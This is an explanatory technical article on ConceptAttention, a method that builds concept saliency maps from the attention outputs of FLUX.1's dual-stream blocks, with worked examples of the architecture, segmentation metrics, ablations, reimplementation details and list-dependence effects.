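# Concept saliency maps from the attention outputs of diffusion transformers

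## How diffusion transformers combine text and image, and what a saliency map shows

A concept saliency map is a heat map laid over an image. It scores each region of the image by how strongly some quantity inside a neural network links that region to a chosen word, such as "dog". Researchers use these maps to study the inner workings of text-to-image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture, and to find objects in ordinary photographs without training a new model.

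Multimodal diffusion transformers (MM-DiTs) are image generators that process pieces of text and pieces of image in the same attention layers. Stability AI introduced the design with Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024, and Black Forest Labs used it in FLUX.1 later that year. In *ConceptAttention*, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) reported that the outputs of these attention layers give sharper maps than the attention weights that earlier methods used. Their method depends on the difference between outputs and weights, which is easy to overlook.

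### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. In training, a real image gets mixed with random noise, and the network learns to work back from the mixture towards the image. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use a variant called rectified flow, in which the mixture lies on a straight line between the two. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, write the line as

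$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the image, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $t$ is the timestep, running from 0 (clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network has to predict the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction that leads from the image to the noise. A perfect prediction would make generation trivial, because $z_t - t(\epsilon - x_0) = x_0$ at every point on the line. But near $t=1$ there is almost no image left to go on, and the best available guess is an average over many possible pictures. So the generator starts from pure noise and takes a series of small steps against the predicted velocity, running the whole network again at each one. *MotifFlow* (2026), a style-transfer method built on FLUX.1, takes 20 such steps. Software often counts timesteps from 0 to 1,000 instead of from 0 to 1, so that timestep 500 means a mixture of roughly half image and half noise.

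The transformer works on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. An autoencoder, a separate network trained beforehand, first shrinks the image by a factor of eight in each direction and stores 16 numbers at each remaining position. The transformer then divides the compressed image into patches of 2 × 2 positions and turns each patch into one token, a vector in the sequence it processes. An image of 512 × 512 pixels therefore becomes a grid of 32 × 32 patches, or 1,024 tokens, each covering 16 × 16 pixels. Every map discussed here is computed from these vectors, one per patch, so it can't follow the edge of an ear more finely than 16 pixels, even after smoothing.

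*Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), an unofficial reconstruction of FLUX.1 from its source code, describes how the model uses two encoders to process the prompt. T5, a language model from Google, produces one vector for each text token, up to 512. Linear layers bring these vectors and the image patches to a common width of 3,072 numbers, and the two form a single sequence in the attention layers. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions, produces a single vector for the whole prompt. FLUX.1 adds this vector to an encoding of the timestep, not to the sequence, and uses the sum to adjust the scaling inside every block.

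### One dual-stream block

The dual-stream block (Black Forest Labs calls it "double-stream") is the most important layer for saliency maps. It keeps one representation of the image patches, $x$, and another of the prompt tokens, $p$. Each is a residual stream, meaning that every block computes an update and adds it to the existing representation. Text and image have separate weights throughout the block and interact in only one operation.

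The block first normalises both streams, with a scale and shift that depend on the timestep and the CLIP vector. It then computes three vectors for every token by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. Patches go through the image matrices $Q_x, K_x, V_x$, and prompt tokens go through the text matrices $Q_p, K_p, V_p$. Next the block strings the two sets together, so that there is one list of queries $q_{xp}$, one of keys $k_{xp}$ and one of values $v_{xp}$, each covering patches and text alike. FLUX.1 also rotates the queries and keys by an angle that encodes each token's position. Then comes the shared step, which Helbling and colleagues write as

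$$o_x, o_p = \mathrm{softmax}(q_{xp}k_{xp}^{T})\,v_{xp}$$

The result splits back into a part for the patches, $o_x$, and a part for the text, $o_p$. Each part passes through another linear layer of its own, is scaled by a gate, and is added to its stream. A separate small feedforward network then updates each stream, and both streams go to the next block.

The equation leaves out two details that *Seg4Diff* (2025), a study of segmentation in these same models, spells out. The block divides the query–key products by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, and it runs the operation several times in parallel on different slices of the vectors, called heads. Written for one head $h$, the operation falls into two steps:

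$$A^h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(Q^h (K^h)^{T}/\sqrt{d_k}\right), \qquad O^h = A^h V^h$$

$A$ holds the attention weights, one number for each pair of tokens. The softmax makes the numbers in each row positive and scales them to sum to one, so a row shows how one token divides its attention among all the tokens. $O$ holds the attention outputs, one vector for each token. Each output vector is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With 1,024 patches and 512 text tokens, $A$ is a 1,536 × 1,536 table for every head, while $O$ is a list of 1,536 vectors.

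Attention weights can be a poor guide to what a token contributes to the output. Suppose a patch puts weight 0.7 on a neighbouring patch with value vector (2, 0), 0.2 on the word "dog" with value (0, 5), and 0.1 on itself with value (1, 1). Its output is (1.5, 1.1). "Dog" has only 0.2 of the weight, but it supplies 1.0 of the 1.1 in the second coordinate because its value vector is long. The weights determine only the proportions in which the values are mixed, not the values themselves. Every token in the block, text or image, draws its output from the same pool of values, which gives the outputs of a word and a patch a common basis for comparison.

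The table $A$ has four regions, according to whether the query and the key come from image or text. Two of them link words with patches. In the image-to-text region, the queries come from patches, and each row shows how much a patch takes from each word. In the text-to-image region, the queries come from words, and each row shows how much a word takes from each patch. *Seg4Diff* builds its maps from the image-to-text region, while the "raw cross attention" that Helbling and colleagues define as their baseline comes from the text-to-image region. Papers call both kinds cross-attention maps, so readers need to check which region was used before comparing results about an MM-DiT's attention maps.

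FLUX.1 does not consist of dual-stream blocks alone. After 19 of them it joins text and image into one sequence and applies 38 single-stream blocks, in which both kinds of token share one set of weights. At the end, as Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe it, the model discards the text tokens and decodes only the image tokens. FLUX.2 keeps the same order of blocks, according to *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026). ConceptAttention reads only the dual-stream blocks, whose separate text stream it exploits. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for steering FLUX.1, also works mainly on these blocks because text and image remain explicitly apart there. It is a sensible choice, but it leaves two thirds of the network unread, and those are the blocks nearest to the finished picture. (Helbling and colleagues put the number of dual-stream blocks at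 18. This is probably a miscount, since both Greenberg and *MotifFlow* have 19.)

### Word heat maps before MM-DiTs

In a diffusion transformer, a saliency map for a word is one number per image patch, stretched to the size of the image and shown as colour. A threshold turns the map into a mask that either includes or excludes each patch. The numbers can come from the attention weights between the word and the patches, which gives an attention-weight map, or from dot products between attention outputs, which gives an output map.

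The earliest of these saliency maps were made from attention weights. Before 2024 most image generators used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image representation in stages and expands it again, with cross-attention layers in between. In these layers the queries come from the image, and the keys and values come from the text. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) set out to find which parts of an image each word of the prompt influences most. They ruled out the two standard methods, gradients and input perturbation. Gradients would have needed a backward pass for every pixel at every timestep, and in pilot experiments even small changes to the input produced a very different image. Their method, DAAM, instead takes the cross-attention weights of Stable Diffusion 2.0, enlarges them to the size of the image, and sums them over heads, layers and timesteps to get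 one heat map per word. Later papers, among them *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026), describe DAAM as averaging the weights. This changes the map only by a constant factor, which has no effect when the threshold is a fraction of the map's maximum, as it is in DAAM.

To test the maps, Tang and colleagues generated images from 100 captions, outlined by hand every countable noun that appeared in them, and measured the overlap between outline and thresholded map. On the 80 object classes of the COCO dataset, DAAM scored 64.8 out of 100, a good result for weights that nobody had trained to outline anything. Marking the entire image as the object scored 20.4, and Mask2Former, a segmentation model trained on human-drawn masks, scored 84.0.

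Measuring agreement with an outline doesn't quite answer their original question, which was about influence. Their findings on adjectives show how the two can differ. The map for a descriptive adjective spread far beyond the noun it modified, which looks like an error if the noun's outline is the standard. Yet when they held the layout of the scene fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole image changed. The map may well have been right about what the adjective did, but it would have received a lower segmentation score for extending beyond the noun.

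MM-DiTs made a different approach attractive because they handle text differently from U-Nets. A U-Net feeds the same text vectors into every cross-attention layer. One can therefore encode a word that is not in the prompt, pass it through any layer's key matrix, and compare it with the image queries there without changing the image. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* describes a procedure of this sort that projects a list of concept words into the key space of every head during generation. Esser and colleagues argued that a fixed text representation limited generators, and in their comparison the MM-DiT clearly outperformed a transformer that used cross-attention for text. In an MM-DiT, however, the text tokens change from block to block, partly in response to the image. The tenth block has no vector for "dog" unless "dog" has already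 gone through the first nine, and a word that goes through them as part of the prompt alters the image.

Helbling and colleagues stress that attention-weight maps of an MM-DiT cover only the words in the prompt. ConceptAttention avoids this limitation by adding text tokens that attend to the image without the image attending to them. The limitation matters most when inspecting an image as the model generates it, because adding words to the prompt would change the image. With a finished photograph, one can write the words of interest into the prompt, as *Seg4Diff* does with prompts such as "car mountain sky water". The case for output maps therefore depends on the quality of the maps as well as the words they can cover.

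### Scoring a map

"Better" in this literature nearly always means better at zero-shot segmentation: labelling the pixels of an image by named class, with a model that has never trained on masks. Helbling and colleagues report three scores, without giving formulas, so the usual definitions have to serve. Take an image of ten patches, three of them dog and seven background, and a map with these scores:

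| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "dog" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Truth | dog | dog | – | dog | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Helbling and colleagues set the threshold at the map's mean score, which is 0.375 here, so patches 1, 2 and 3 count as dog. Two of these are correct, one is a false alarm, and patch 4 is a miss.

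Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labeled correctly, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. It can be high even when the labels miss a small object entirely. In this example, a map with no pixels labeled as dog would still score 70%.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. For the dog that is 2 patches out of 4, or 50%, and for the background 6 out of 8, or 75%. The mean over the two classes, the mIoU, is 62.5%. The map with no dog gets 0% and 70%, so its mIoU is only 35%. The gap between accuracy and mIoU can be even larger in practice. In Helbling and colleagues' tests on photographs with several classes of object, DAAM reached an accuracy of 62.89% but an mIoU of 10.97%. Papers compute mIoU differently, so their results are comparable only when the protocol is the same. Tang and colleagues averaged over pairs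 of predicted and true object masks, with no background class, which would give 50% on the toy image instead of 62.5%.

Average precision doesn't use a threshold. It ranks the patches by score, computes the fraction of patches so far that are dog at each true dog patch, and averages the results. Here the fractions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, with a mean of about 92%. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this figure over a dataset. The toy map scores much higher on this measure than on mIoU because its ranking is nearly right and only the threshold is badly placed. A method with a high mAP and a mediocre mIoU often has the same problem.

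The images come from two photograph datasets. ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 images from 445 categories. Most show one central object, so the dataset works even for methods that produce a single map per image and can't take a class name. Helbling and colleagues also use two sets of images from PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard segmentation benchmark. The first has 930 images that each contain a single class, and the second has 1,449 that can contain several. For the second set, they drop the threshold and label each patch with the highest-scoring concept, so the "dog" map has to score higher than the "sofa" map on the dog and lower on the sofa. They report accuracy and mIoU for this set, but not mAP.

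Both collections contain real pictures, whereas Tang and colleagues had tested DAAM on images that the model itself had generated. To score ConceptAttention, its developers compress a photograph with the autoencoder, add noise up to a chosen timestep, and run the result through FLUX.1. The benchmark figures therefore measure how well the network's internals locate things in a picture it did not generate.

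## How ConceptAttention builds a vector for each concept

ConceptAttention gives each word of interest its own token and runs it through FLUX.1's dual-stream blocks alongside the prompt. These concept tokens attend to the image patches, but neither the patches nor the prompt tokens attend to them. At every block, each concept token's attention output includes information from the image. This output is the concept vector, which the method later compares with the patches to make a saliency map. The procedure needs no training because FLUX.1's existing text weights process the new tokens.

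### From word to concept vector

The user lists $r$ concept words, such as "dog", "grass", "tree" and "background", and T5 turns each into a starting vector $c^0$. T5's vector for a word in a prompt depends on the surrounding words, so "crane" gets different vectors in "a crane lifting steel" and "a crane among the reeds". A concept word has no sentence around it, so if it is ambiguous, only the image and the other concepts on the list can clarify its meaning.

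At each dual-stream block, the concept tokens go through the text side's layer normalisation and then through the matrices that FLUX.1 uses for prompt tokens:

$$q_c = [Q_p c_1, \dots, Q_p c_r], \quad k_c = [K_p c_1, \dots, K_p c_r], \quad v_c = [V_p c_1, \dots, V_p c_r]$$

The image patches already have keys $k_x$ and values $v_x$ from the image matrices. The method appends those of the concepts to make joint lists:

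$$k_{xc} = [k_x, k_c], \qquad v_{xc} = [v_x, v_c]$$

The concepts supply the only queries:

$$o_c = \mathrm{softmax}(q_c k_{xc}^{T})\,v_{xc}$$

Each row of $o_c$ is one concept vector, a weighted sum of value vectors from the patches and the concepts. If most of the weight for "dog" is on the patches that show a dog, its vector will consist mainly of values from those patches. The vector for "dog" therefore differs between pictures and between blocks.

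Concept tokens do not attend to the prompt tokens, so they get information from the prompt only through image patches that have attended to it. The prompt token "dog" also attends to the rest of the prompt, so its vector differs from that of the concept token "dog", even in the same picture.

The extra attention adds little computation. With four concepts and the 1,024 patches of a 512 × 512 image, each head computes 4 × 1,028 additional weights, about 4,100. The ordinary attention table for the same image and 512 text tokens has about 2.4 million entries. Helbling and colleagues report a minimal effect on speed and memory.

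The concept tokens then need an update, or they would not fit the next block, whose weights expect text vectors that have been through all the earlier ones. FLUX.1's text-side layers do this in two steps:

$$c^{L+1} \leftarrow c^{L} + \alpha_1 (P o_c)$$

$$c^{L+1} \leftarrow c^{L+1} + \alpha_2\, \mathrm{MLP}\big((1+\gamma)\,\mathrm{lnorm}(c^{L+1}) + \beta\big)$$

Here $L$ is the block's index, $P$ is the linear layer that follows attention, and MLP is the small feedforward network. The gates $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ control how much each step adds. The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ adjust the normalised vector before it enters the MLP. All four come from the modulation layer, which computes them from the timestep and the CLIP vector. In a copy of FLUX.1's block code on Hugging Face, this layer produces one shift, scale and gate for attention and another set for the MLP. The equations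 omit the scale and shift that FLUX.1 applies before attention.

The result is a third residual stream next to those of the image and the prompt. In outline, with normalisation and modulation folded into the functions, one pass through the blocks looks like this:

```
c = T5(concepts)                        # one vector per word

for block in dual_stream_blocks:
    # FLUX.1's ordinary computation
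    q_x, k_x, v_x = block.image_qkv(x)
    q_p, k_p, v_p = block.text_qkv(p)
    o_x, o_p = attention([q_x, q_p], [k_x, k_p], [v_x, v_p])

    # the addition: concepts attend to patches and concepts
    q_c, k_c, v_c = block.text_qkv(c)
    o_c = attention(q_c, [k_x, k_c], [v_x, v_c])

    save(o_x, o_c)                      # needed for the map

    x = block.image_update(x, o_x)
    p = block.text_update(p, o_p)
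    c = block.text_update(c, o_c)       # same weights as for p
```

The concept stream must start at the first block even if the map uses only later ones, because each block works on the vectors from the previous one. The stream ends with the last dual-stream block. Helbling and colleagues number these blocks from 0 to 18 in their Hugging Face demo, which makes 19, but they give the total as 18 in their paper.

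### Why the image stays the same

Adding a word to the prompt changes the picture even when the word is unrelated to it, because the softmax makes all tokens share a fixed total of attention. In the earlier example, the patch had weights of 0.7 on its neighbour, 0.2 on "dog" and 0.1 on itself, and its output was (1.5, 1.1). If the prompt also contains "grass", with value (3, 0), and "grass" matches the patch's query as well as "dog" does, those weights fall to 0.58, 0.17 and 0.08, "grass" gets 0.17, and the output becomes (1.75, 0.92). The next block then starts from a different patch vector, and the difference spreads to other patches.

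ConceptAttention avoids this by leaving the concept keys and values out of the lists that patches and prompt tokens use. FLUX.1's ordinary attention equation still produces the outputs for patches and prompt tokens, so $x$ and $p$ are unchanged after the first block, and each later block receives its usual inputs. The single-stream blocks never receive the concept tokens, and the predicted velocity at each denoising step is also unchanged. With the same prompt and random noise, FLUX.1 generates the same picture whether the user asks about four concepts, nine or none. This means that the concept tokens have no influence on the picture, which matters for any claim that the maps explain how the model made it.

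Because the list doesn't affect the image, it can contain any word. The Hugging Face demo suggests "dog", "grass", "tree" and "background" for the prompt "A dog by a tree", and "man", "dirt", "ocean" and "sky" for "A man on the beach". In the second list, only "man" is in the prompt. A user can also list an object that appears in the image but not in the prompt.

The demo also draws an attention-weight map for each concept, but shows an empty grey square instead if the word is not in the prompt. According to a comment in the code, a map for such a word exists only because of "ConceptAttention's causal attention mechanism". ("Causal" is a term from language models for attention that runs in one direction.) So the concept stream can also produce attention-weight maps for words outside the prompt, by comparing a concept's query with the image keys. The one-way rule is enough to make this possible,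 so it gives output maps no advantage over attention-weight maps that use the same concept tokens.

### Attention to the image and among the concepts

A concept token attends to two kinds of token, patches and concepts. Helbling and colleagues tested what each contributes by switching them off in turn and scoring the resulting maps on ImageNet-Segmentation:

| Concept tokens attend to | Accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
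|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.63 | 35.72 | 70.21 |
| Concepts only | 51.68 | 34.85 | 69.36 |
| Image only | 76.51 | 61.96 | 86.73 |
| Image and concepts | 83.07 | 71.04 | 90.45 |

In the first two conditions, no information from the patches reaches the concept stream, so the vector for "dog" is the same for every photograph if the prompt, timestep and list of concepts don't change. Once thresholded, maps made from these fixed vectors are hardly better than chance. Flipping a coin for every patch would give an accuracy of 50% and, if the object fills 30% of the image, an mIoU of about 32%.

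Letting the concept tokens attend to the image raises the mIoU by 26 points. Letting them also attend to one another adds another 9, but doing so without attention to the image lowers the score slightly. Those 9 points account for most of ConceptAttention's 11-point lead over FLUX.1's raw cross-attention maps, which show attention weights and reached 59.90 on the same benchmark.

Helbling and colleagues hypothesize that attention among concepts lets the vectors repel each other, so that two concepts don't end up with nearly the same content. The ablation doesn't test this, because it measures how well the maps match the outlines, not how far apart the vectors are. It also isn't obvious how attention would cause the repulsion. The softmax gives only positive weights, so two concepts that attend to each other each take in some of the other's value vector, which would seem to make them more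 alike. If they do move apart, the cause must be how the learned value, projection and MLP weights transform the mixture.

Two simpler explanations are possible. The list $k_{xc}$ contains every concept's own key, so turning off attention among the concepts also stops each token from attending to itself. Part of the gain may come from "dog" keeping some of its own value in its output, regardless of what else is on the list. The text weights may also work badly when there is no text to attend to. During training, a text token in FLUX.1 could always attend to other text. A concept token that can attend only to patches has to spread all its attention over the image, even when nothing there matches the word. That could easily happen with "grass" or "sky", which Helbling and colleagues included among the fixed background concepts for every image in the benchmark.

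Testing a condition in which each concept attends to the patches and itself, but not to the other concepts, would help separate these explanations. If the mIoU stayed near 71, repulsion could not be the reason for the gain. Measuring the similarity between concept vectors with and without the shared attention would test the hypothesis more directly.

Because the concepts attend to one another, each concept's vector depends on the whole list. Replacing "grass" with "carpet" changes the vector for "dog", even though the image is the same. Two people who map the same word in the same picture can therefore get different results if their other concepts differ, so a published map is reproducible only if the full list comes with it.

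### Details that a reimplementation has to settle

The equations above are simplified, and a working version needs decisions that Helbling and colleagues don't spell out. Their demo imports the attention step from a separate package, `concept_attention`, so anyone rebuilding the method should check the points below against that package.

The first decision is which position to give the concept tokens. The block code on Hugging Face passes the attention function a positional code, which sets the rotation of the queries and keys. The concept tokens need one too, but the paper doesn't mention it. FLUX.1 gives all its prompt tokens position zero and relies on T5 to encode word order. The natural choice would be to give the concept tokens position zero too, so that the order of the list makes no difference. If each concept had a different position, "dog, grass" and "grass, dog" could produce different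 maps.

The concept stream uses the same modulation weights as the prompt, but the paper also doesn't state which text CLIP encodes to produce the vector those weights take as input. It could be the prompt, the list of concepts or each concept separately. If it is the prompt, the prompt affects the concept vectors outside attention, through the scales, shifts and gates of every block. For photographs, the demo makes the prompt optional and substitutes an empty string when none is given, so CLIP would then encode no text.

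The scaling of the attention scores could matter most. The usual convention is to divide the query–key products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ before the softmax, and *FreeCus* (2025), a method for putting a given subject into new pictures, describes FLUX.1 this way. The pseudo-code in the ConceptAttention paper applies the softmax first and then multiplies the result by `scale`, which it doesn't define.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ before the softmax gives a different result from scaling afterwards. Each head in FLUX.1 works with vectors of 128 numbers, so $\sqrt{d_k}$ is about 11.3. Suppose a concept's products with two patches are 22.6 and 11.3. Dividing first gives 2 and 1, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Without the division, the first patch gets more than 99.99% of the weight. If `scale` is $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, multiplying by it afterwards shortens the resulting vector to about 9% of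 its length but doesn't change the patches' relative weights. The concept vector would then be close to a copy of one patch's value vector instead of an average over the whole object.

The most likely explanation is a misplaced term in the pseudo-code. The paper's equations omit the scaling for both the ordinary attention and the concepts, so we can't use them to check this. But anyone who copied the pseudo-code literally would run a different method from the one they would expect based on *FreeCus* and the original FLUX.1 design.

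### One token per word

ConceptAttention assigns one vector to each concept, so Helbling and colleagues require every concept to be a single token. T5's tokenizer keeps a common word such as "dog" as one token, but it may split a rare word into several, and a phrase always has more than one.

For the benchmark, ConceptAttention shortened the class names to fit, so that "Maltese dog" became "dog", and assumed that the class in each photograph was known in advance. The test therefore measures whether the method can find the dog in a picture that certainly contains one. It can't show whether the method distinguishes a Maltese from a poodle, since both would be labeled "dog". This makes the test less fine-grained than the 445 categories of ImageNet-Segmentation suggest.

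The paper gives no procedure for phrases. One option is to give each token of "hot air balloon" its own place in the concept stream and average the three maps, but then "hot" and "air" count as much as "balloon". Another is to average the three T5 vectors at the start, but this produces an input unlike any that the text weights were trained on. A third is to encode the whole phrase with T5 and keep only the vector for "balloon", which includes some context from the rest of the phrase. The paper reports no results for any of these. For the prompt "A hot air balloon", the Hugging Face demo suggests just "balloon" as the concept. Users can still enter phrases, because the demo checks only that the list has between one and nine entries.

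Shortening a name to its noun loses little when the noun alone identifies the object. It fails when the other words are needed to tell objects apart, as with "the red car" next to a blue one. Entering "red" and "car" as separate concepts doesn't solve this, because the procedure has no step that joins them into one description. When each patch takes the label of its highest-scoring concept, a patch on the red car can be labeled "red" or "car", but not both.

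## How attention outputs become a map

During a forward pass, each dual-stream block of FLUX.1 produces an attention output for each image patch. With ConceptAttention, each block also produces a concept vector for each word on the user's list. To draw a map, the method takes the dot product of each patch's output with each concept vector and applies a softmax across the concepts at each patch. It then averages the results over several blocks and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

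### From two vectors to one number

Helbling and colleagues write the first two steps as

$$\phi(o_x, o_c) = \mathrm{softmax}(o_x o_c^{T})$$

For a 512 × 512 image and four concepts, $o_x o_c^{T}$ is a table with 1,024 rows and four columns. The softmax normalizes each row, so the four numbers for each patch add up to one. The "dog" column, laid out as a 32 × 32 grid, is one block's map for "dog".

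The patch in the earlier example had the output (1.5, 1.1). Suppose the concept vector for "dog" is (0.6, 1.0) and the one for "grass" is (1.4, −1.0). The patch scores 0.9 + 1.1 = 2 for "dog" and 2.1 − 1.1 = 1 for "grass", and the softmax gives

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1} \approx 0.73, \qquad \frac{e^1}{e^2+e^1} \approx 0.27$$

Each attention output vector in FLUX.1 has 3,072 numbers, which are the outputs of 24 heads laid end to end. The dot product of two such vectors is the sum of 24 dot products, one per head, so every head contributes and nobody has to choose among them.

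A dot product depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. Doubling the length of the patch's output would give scores of 4 and 2 and raise "dog" to 0.88, but "dog" would score higher than "grass" either way. Doubling the length of the "grass" vector instead would produce a tie. A concept with a long vector therefore gets more extreme scores across the image, and it can score highest on patches whose outputs are closer in direction to another concept's vector.

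The softmax keeps only the differences between a patch's scores. A patch that scores −5 for "dog" and −6 for "grass" matches neither word, but it gets 0.73 and 0.27, as does any patch that scores "dog" one point higher. The 0.73 means that "dog" fits better than "grass", not that there is a 73% chance the patch shows a dog. The values at each patch add up to one across the listed words, even if the patch shows none of them. With only one word on the list, every patch in every picture gets 1, which is one reason to include background words such as "sky". Helbling and colleagues found that the maps segment photographs better with the softmax than without it.

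The third step averages the blocks' maps:

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{L=1}^{|L|}\phi(o_x^{L}, o_c^{L})$$

Because the softmax comes before the average, no block can contribute more than 1 to any patch, however large its dot products are. Suppose two blocks score a patch 2 for "dog" and 1 for "grass", while a third scores it 1 for "dog" and 4 for "grass". The "dog" shares are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.503, so the patch is labeled "dog". Averaging the raw scores first gives 1.67 for "dog" and 2 for "grass". The softmax then gives "grass" a share of 0.58, so the patch is labeled "grass". A reimplementation that swaps the two operations can label some patches differently.

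The last step is to enlarge the map. *MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026), a method for refining maps of this kind, resizes every photograph to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, which gives a grid of 64 × 64 patches. It picks the highest-scoring concept at each patch and then enlarges the labels. Enlarging the scores first and then picking a concept at each pixel would put the edges in slightly different places. If "dog" scores 0.73 at one patch and 0.12 at the next, and "grass" has the rest, linear interpolation puts the boundary 38% of the way between the two centres instead of halfway. That is a shift of about two pixels, and each patch is 16 pixels wide.

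The size of the original photograph matters more. In Chakraborty and colleagues' setup, a patch covers about 8 × 6 pixels of a typical PASCAL VOC photograph, but 32 × 16 pixels of an image from Cityscapes, a dataset of large street photographs. Some thin objects there are no wider than one patch.

### A map is relative to its list of words

Now add "puppy" to the list and suppose that the patch scores 2 for it, the same as for "dog":

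| Concept | Score | Share without "puppy" | Share with "puppy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| grass | 1 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| puppy | 2 | – | 0.42 |

The value for "dog" has fallen from 0.73 to 0.42, although the image and the patch's score for "dog" have not changed. The drop is largest on the animal itself. On a patch of lawn that scores 0 for "dog", 2 for "grass" and 0 for "puppy", the value for "dog" falls only from 0.12 to 0.11. A near-synonym therefore reduces the contrast between the dog and its surroundings, whereas a threshold could correct for even dimming across the whole map.

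This example holds the scores fixed. In a real run, "puppy" would also take part in the attention among concepts and alter the vectors for "dog" and "grass", so the scores would change too. The final value for "dog" could be above or below 0.42.

A map shows how well a word fits each patch compared with the other words on the list. A faint "dog" map can mean that the image contains no dog, or that the list contains another word that fits the dog equally well. Conversely, if nothing on the list describes the lawn, its patches are still divided among the listed words, and "dog" may get a large share of them. Values from maps made with different lists aren't comparable, even for the same image.

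Benchmark scores depend on the list too. For PASCAL VOC, Chakraborty and colleagues give the model only the classes that appear in each image, plus seven words for the background: "background", "floor", "grass", "tree", "sky", "wall" and "road". For ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes, they list all 150 classes for every image. They warn that the choice between the two protocols changes the scores substantially and is the most likely reason for a failed reproduction. The shorter list makes the task easier because it rules out every class that isn't in the image.

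### Measuring one word's effect on another

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, measure this dependence with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it together. A player's value is the change in the result when that player joins a group, averaged over all the groups the player could have joined. Here the players are the concepts on the list, and the result is one concept's share of a patch.

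For concepts $i$ and $j$ on a list of $d$ words, the effect of $j$ on $i$'s map is

$$\varphi_{j\to i} = \sum_{S} \frac{1}{(d-1)\binom{d-2}{|S|}}\Big[\phi_i(S\cup\{i,j\}) - \phi_i(S\cup\{i\})\Big]$$

where $S$ runs over all subsets of the other words and $\phi_i(S)$ is $i$'s share when only the words in $S$ are in the softmax.

In the three-word example, adding "puppy" to a list with only "dog" lowers the share of "dog" from 1 to 0.5, and adding it to a list with "dog" and "grass" lowers that share from 0.73 to 0.42. The average change, −0.40, is the effect of "puppy" on "dog". The same calculation gives −0.17 for the effect of "grass" on "dog". Adding both effects to 1, the share of "dog" on its own, gives the final 0.42, apart from rounding. The effects are asymmetric, since "dog" lowers the share of "grass" by 0.42, far more than "grass" lowers that of "dog".

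Testing every sublist separately would require a huge number of forward passes, so Baniecki and colleagues run FLUX.1-schnell once with the full list. They store the dot products, average them over the blocks, and then vary only which words enter the softmax. The experiment therefore measures the same thing as the "puppy" example and leaves out how attention among concepts changes the vectors. Adding a term to a softmax always lowers the other shares, so every measured effect between two words must be negative. If listing "grass" improved the vector for "dog", as Helbling and colleagues' gain from attention among concepts suggests is possible, this measurement would miss it.

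Baniecki and colleagues show effects between pairs of words as maps for example images. Their dataset-wide scores concern the combined effect of a long list. Helbling and colleagues' single-class test had listed only the class in the photograph and some background words. Baniecki and colleagues instead listed all 20 PASCAL VOC classes at once, together with five background words, and used a list of the same length for COCO. They compared ordinary ConceptAttention with a version that replaces each concept's share by its average over all sublists. In the toy example, this average is 0.68 for "dog" instead of 0.42. The table gives mIoU in percent:

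| Photographs | ConceptAttention | Averaged over sublists |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, one class per image | 64.5 | 76.8 |
| PASCAL VOC, several classes | 47.6 | 55.3 |
| COCO, one class per image | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| COCO, several classes | 35.0 | 39.0 |

They also added extra words to the list step by step. On average, ConceptAttention's scores fell as the list grew, while the averaged version's stayed about the same. This is good evidence that irrelevant words damage the maps. As a rough comparison, Helbling and colleagues had reported an mIoU of 76.45 with the short list on nearly the same set of VOC photographs.

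It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from averaging over sublists, because the new version also averages the dot products before the softmax instead of afterwards, and the ablations don't test that change separately. When each patch is assigned its best class, averaging over sublists can't change which of two classes ranks higher, because the one with the higher score also has the higher average share. So the gains on images with several classes must come from averaging before the softmax, or from a shift in the balance between the classes and the five background words.

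The accuracy figures fit the second explanation. On VOC images with several classes, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 80.3%, but Baniecki and colleagues counted only pixels that belong to one of the 20 classes. Labeling more of the background as objects therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, though it does reduce mIoU, which rose by less than 8 points. On images with one class, the threshold applies to the map for that class alone, so averaging over sublists can improve the result directly.

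### Which blocks to average

Helbling and colleagues average over the last ten of FLUX.1's 19 dual-stream blocks. Baniecki and colleagues, who follow the same setup, number them 9 to 18. Counting from zero with the miscounted total of 18 would instead give blocks 8 to 17, which leaves out the deepest block.

Helbling and colleagues expected deeper blocks to have more refined representations, so they scored each block separately on ImageNet-Segmentation. Deeper blocks did give better maps by all three measures, and combining every block gave better maps than any single one. However, their main experiments use only the last ten blocks. This is reasonable if the early blocks are weak, but comparing all blocks with single blocks doesn't show that ten are better than all 19.

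In *MAVISEG*, Chakraborty and colleagues also read FLUX.1-schnell, testing blocks 10 to 18 one at a time on PASCAL VOC. The scores alternated between sharp peaks and troughs from one block to the next rather than rising steadily with depth. Refining the maps raised every block's score, with the largest gains in the weak blocks, but did not change the blocks' ranking.

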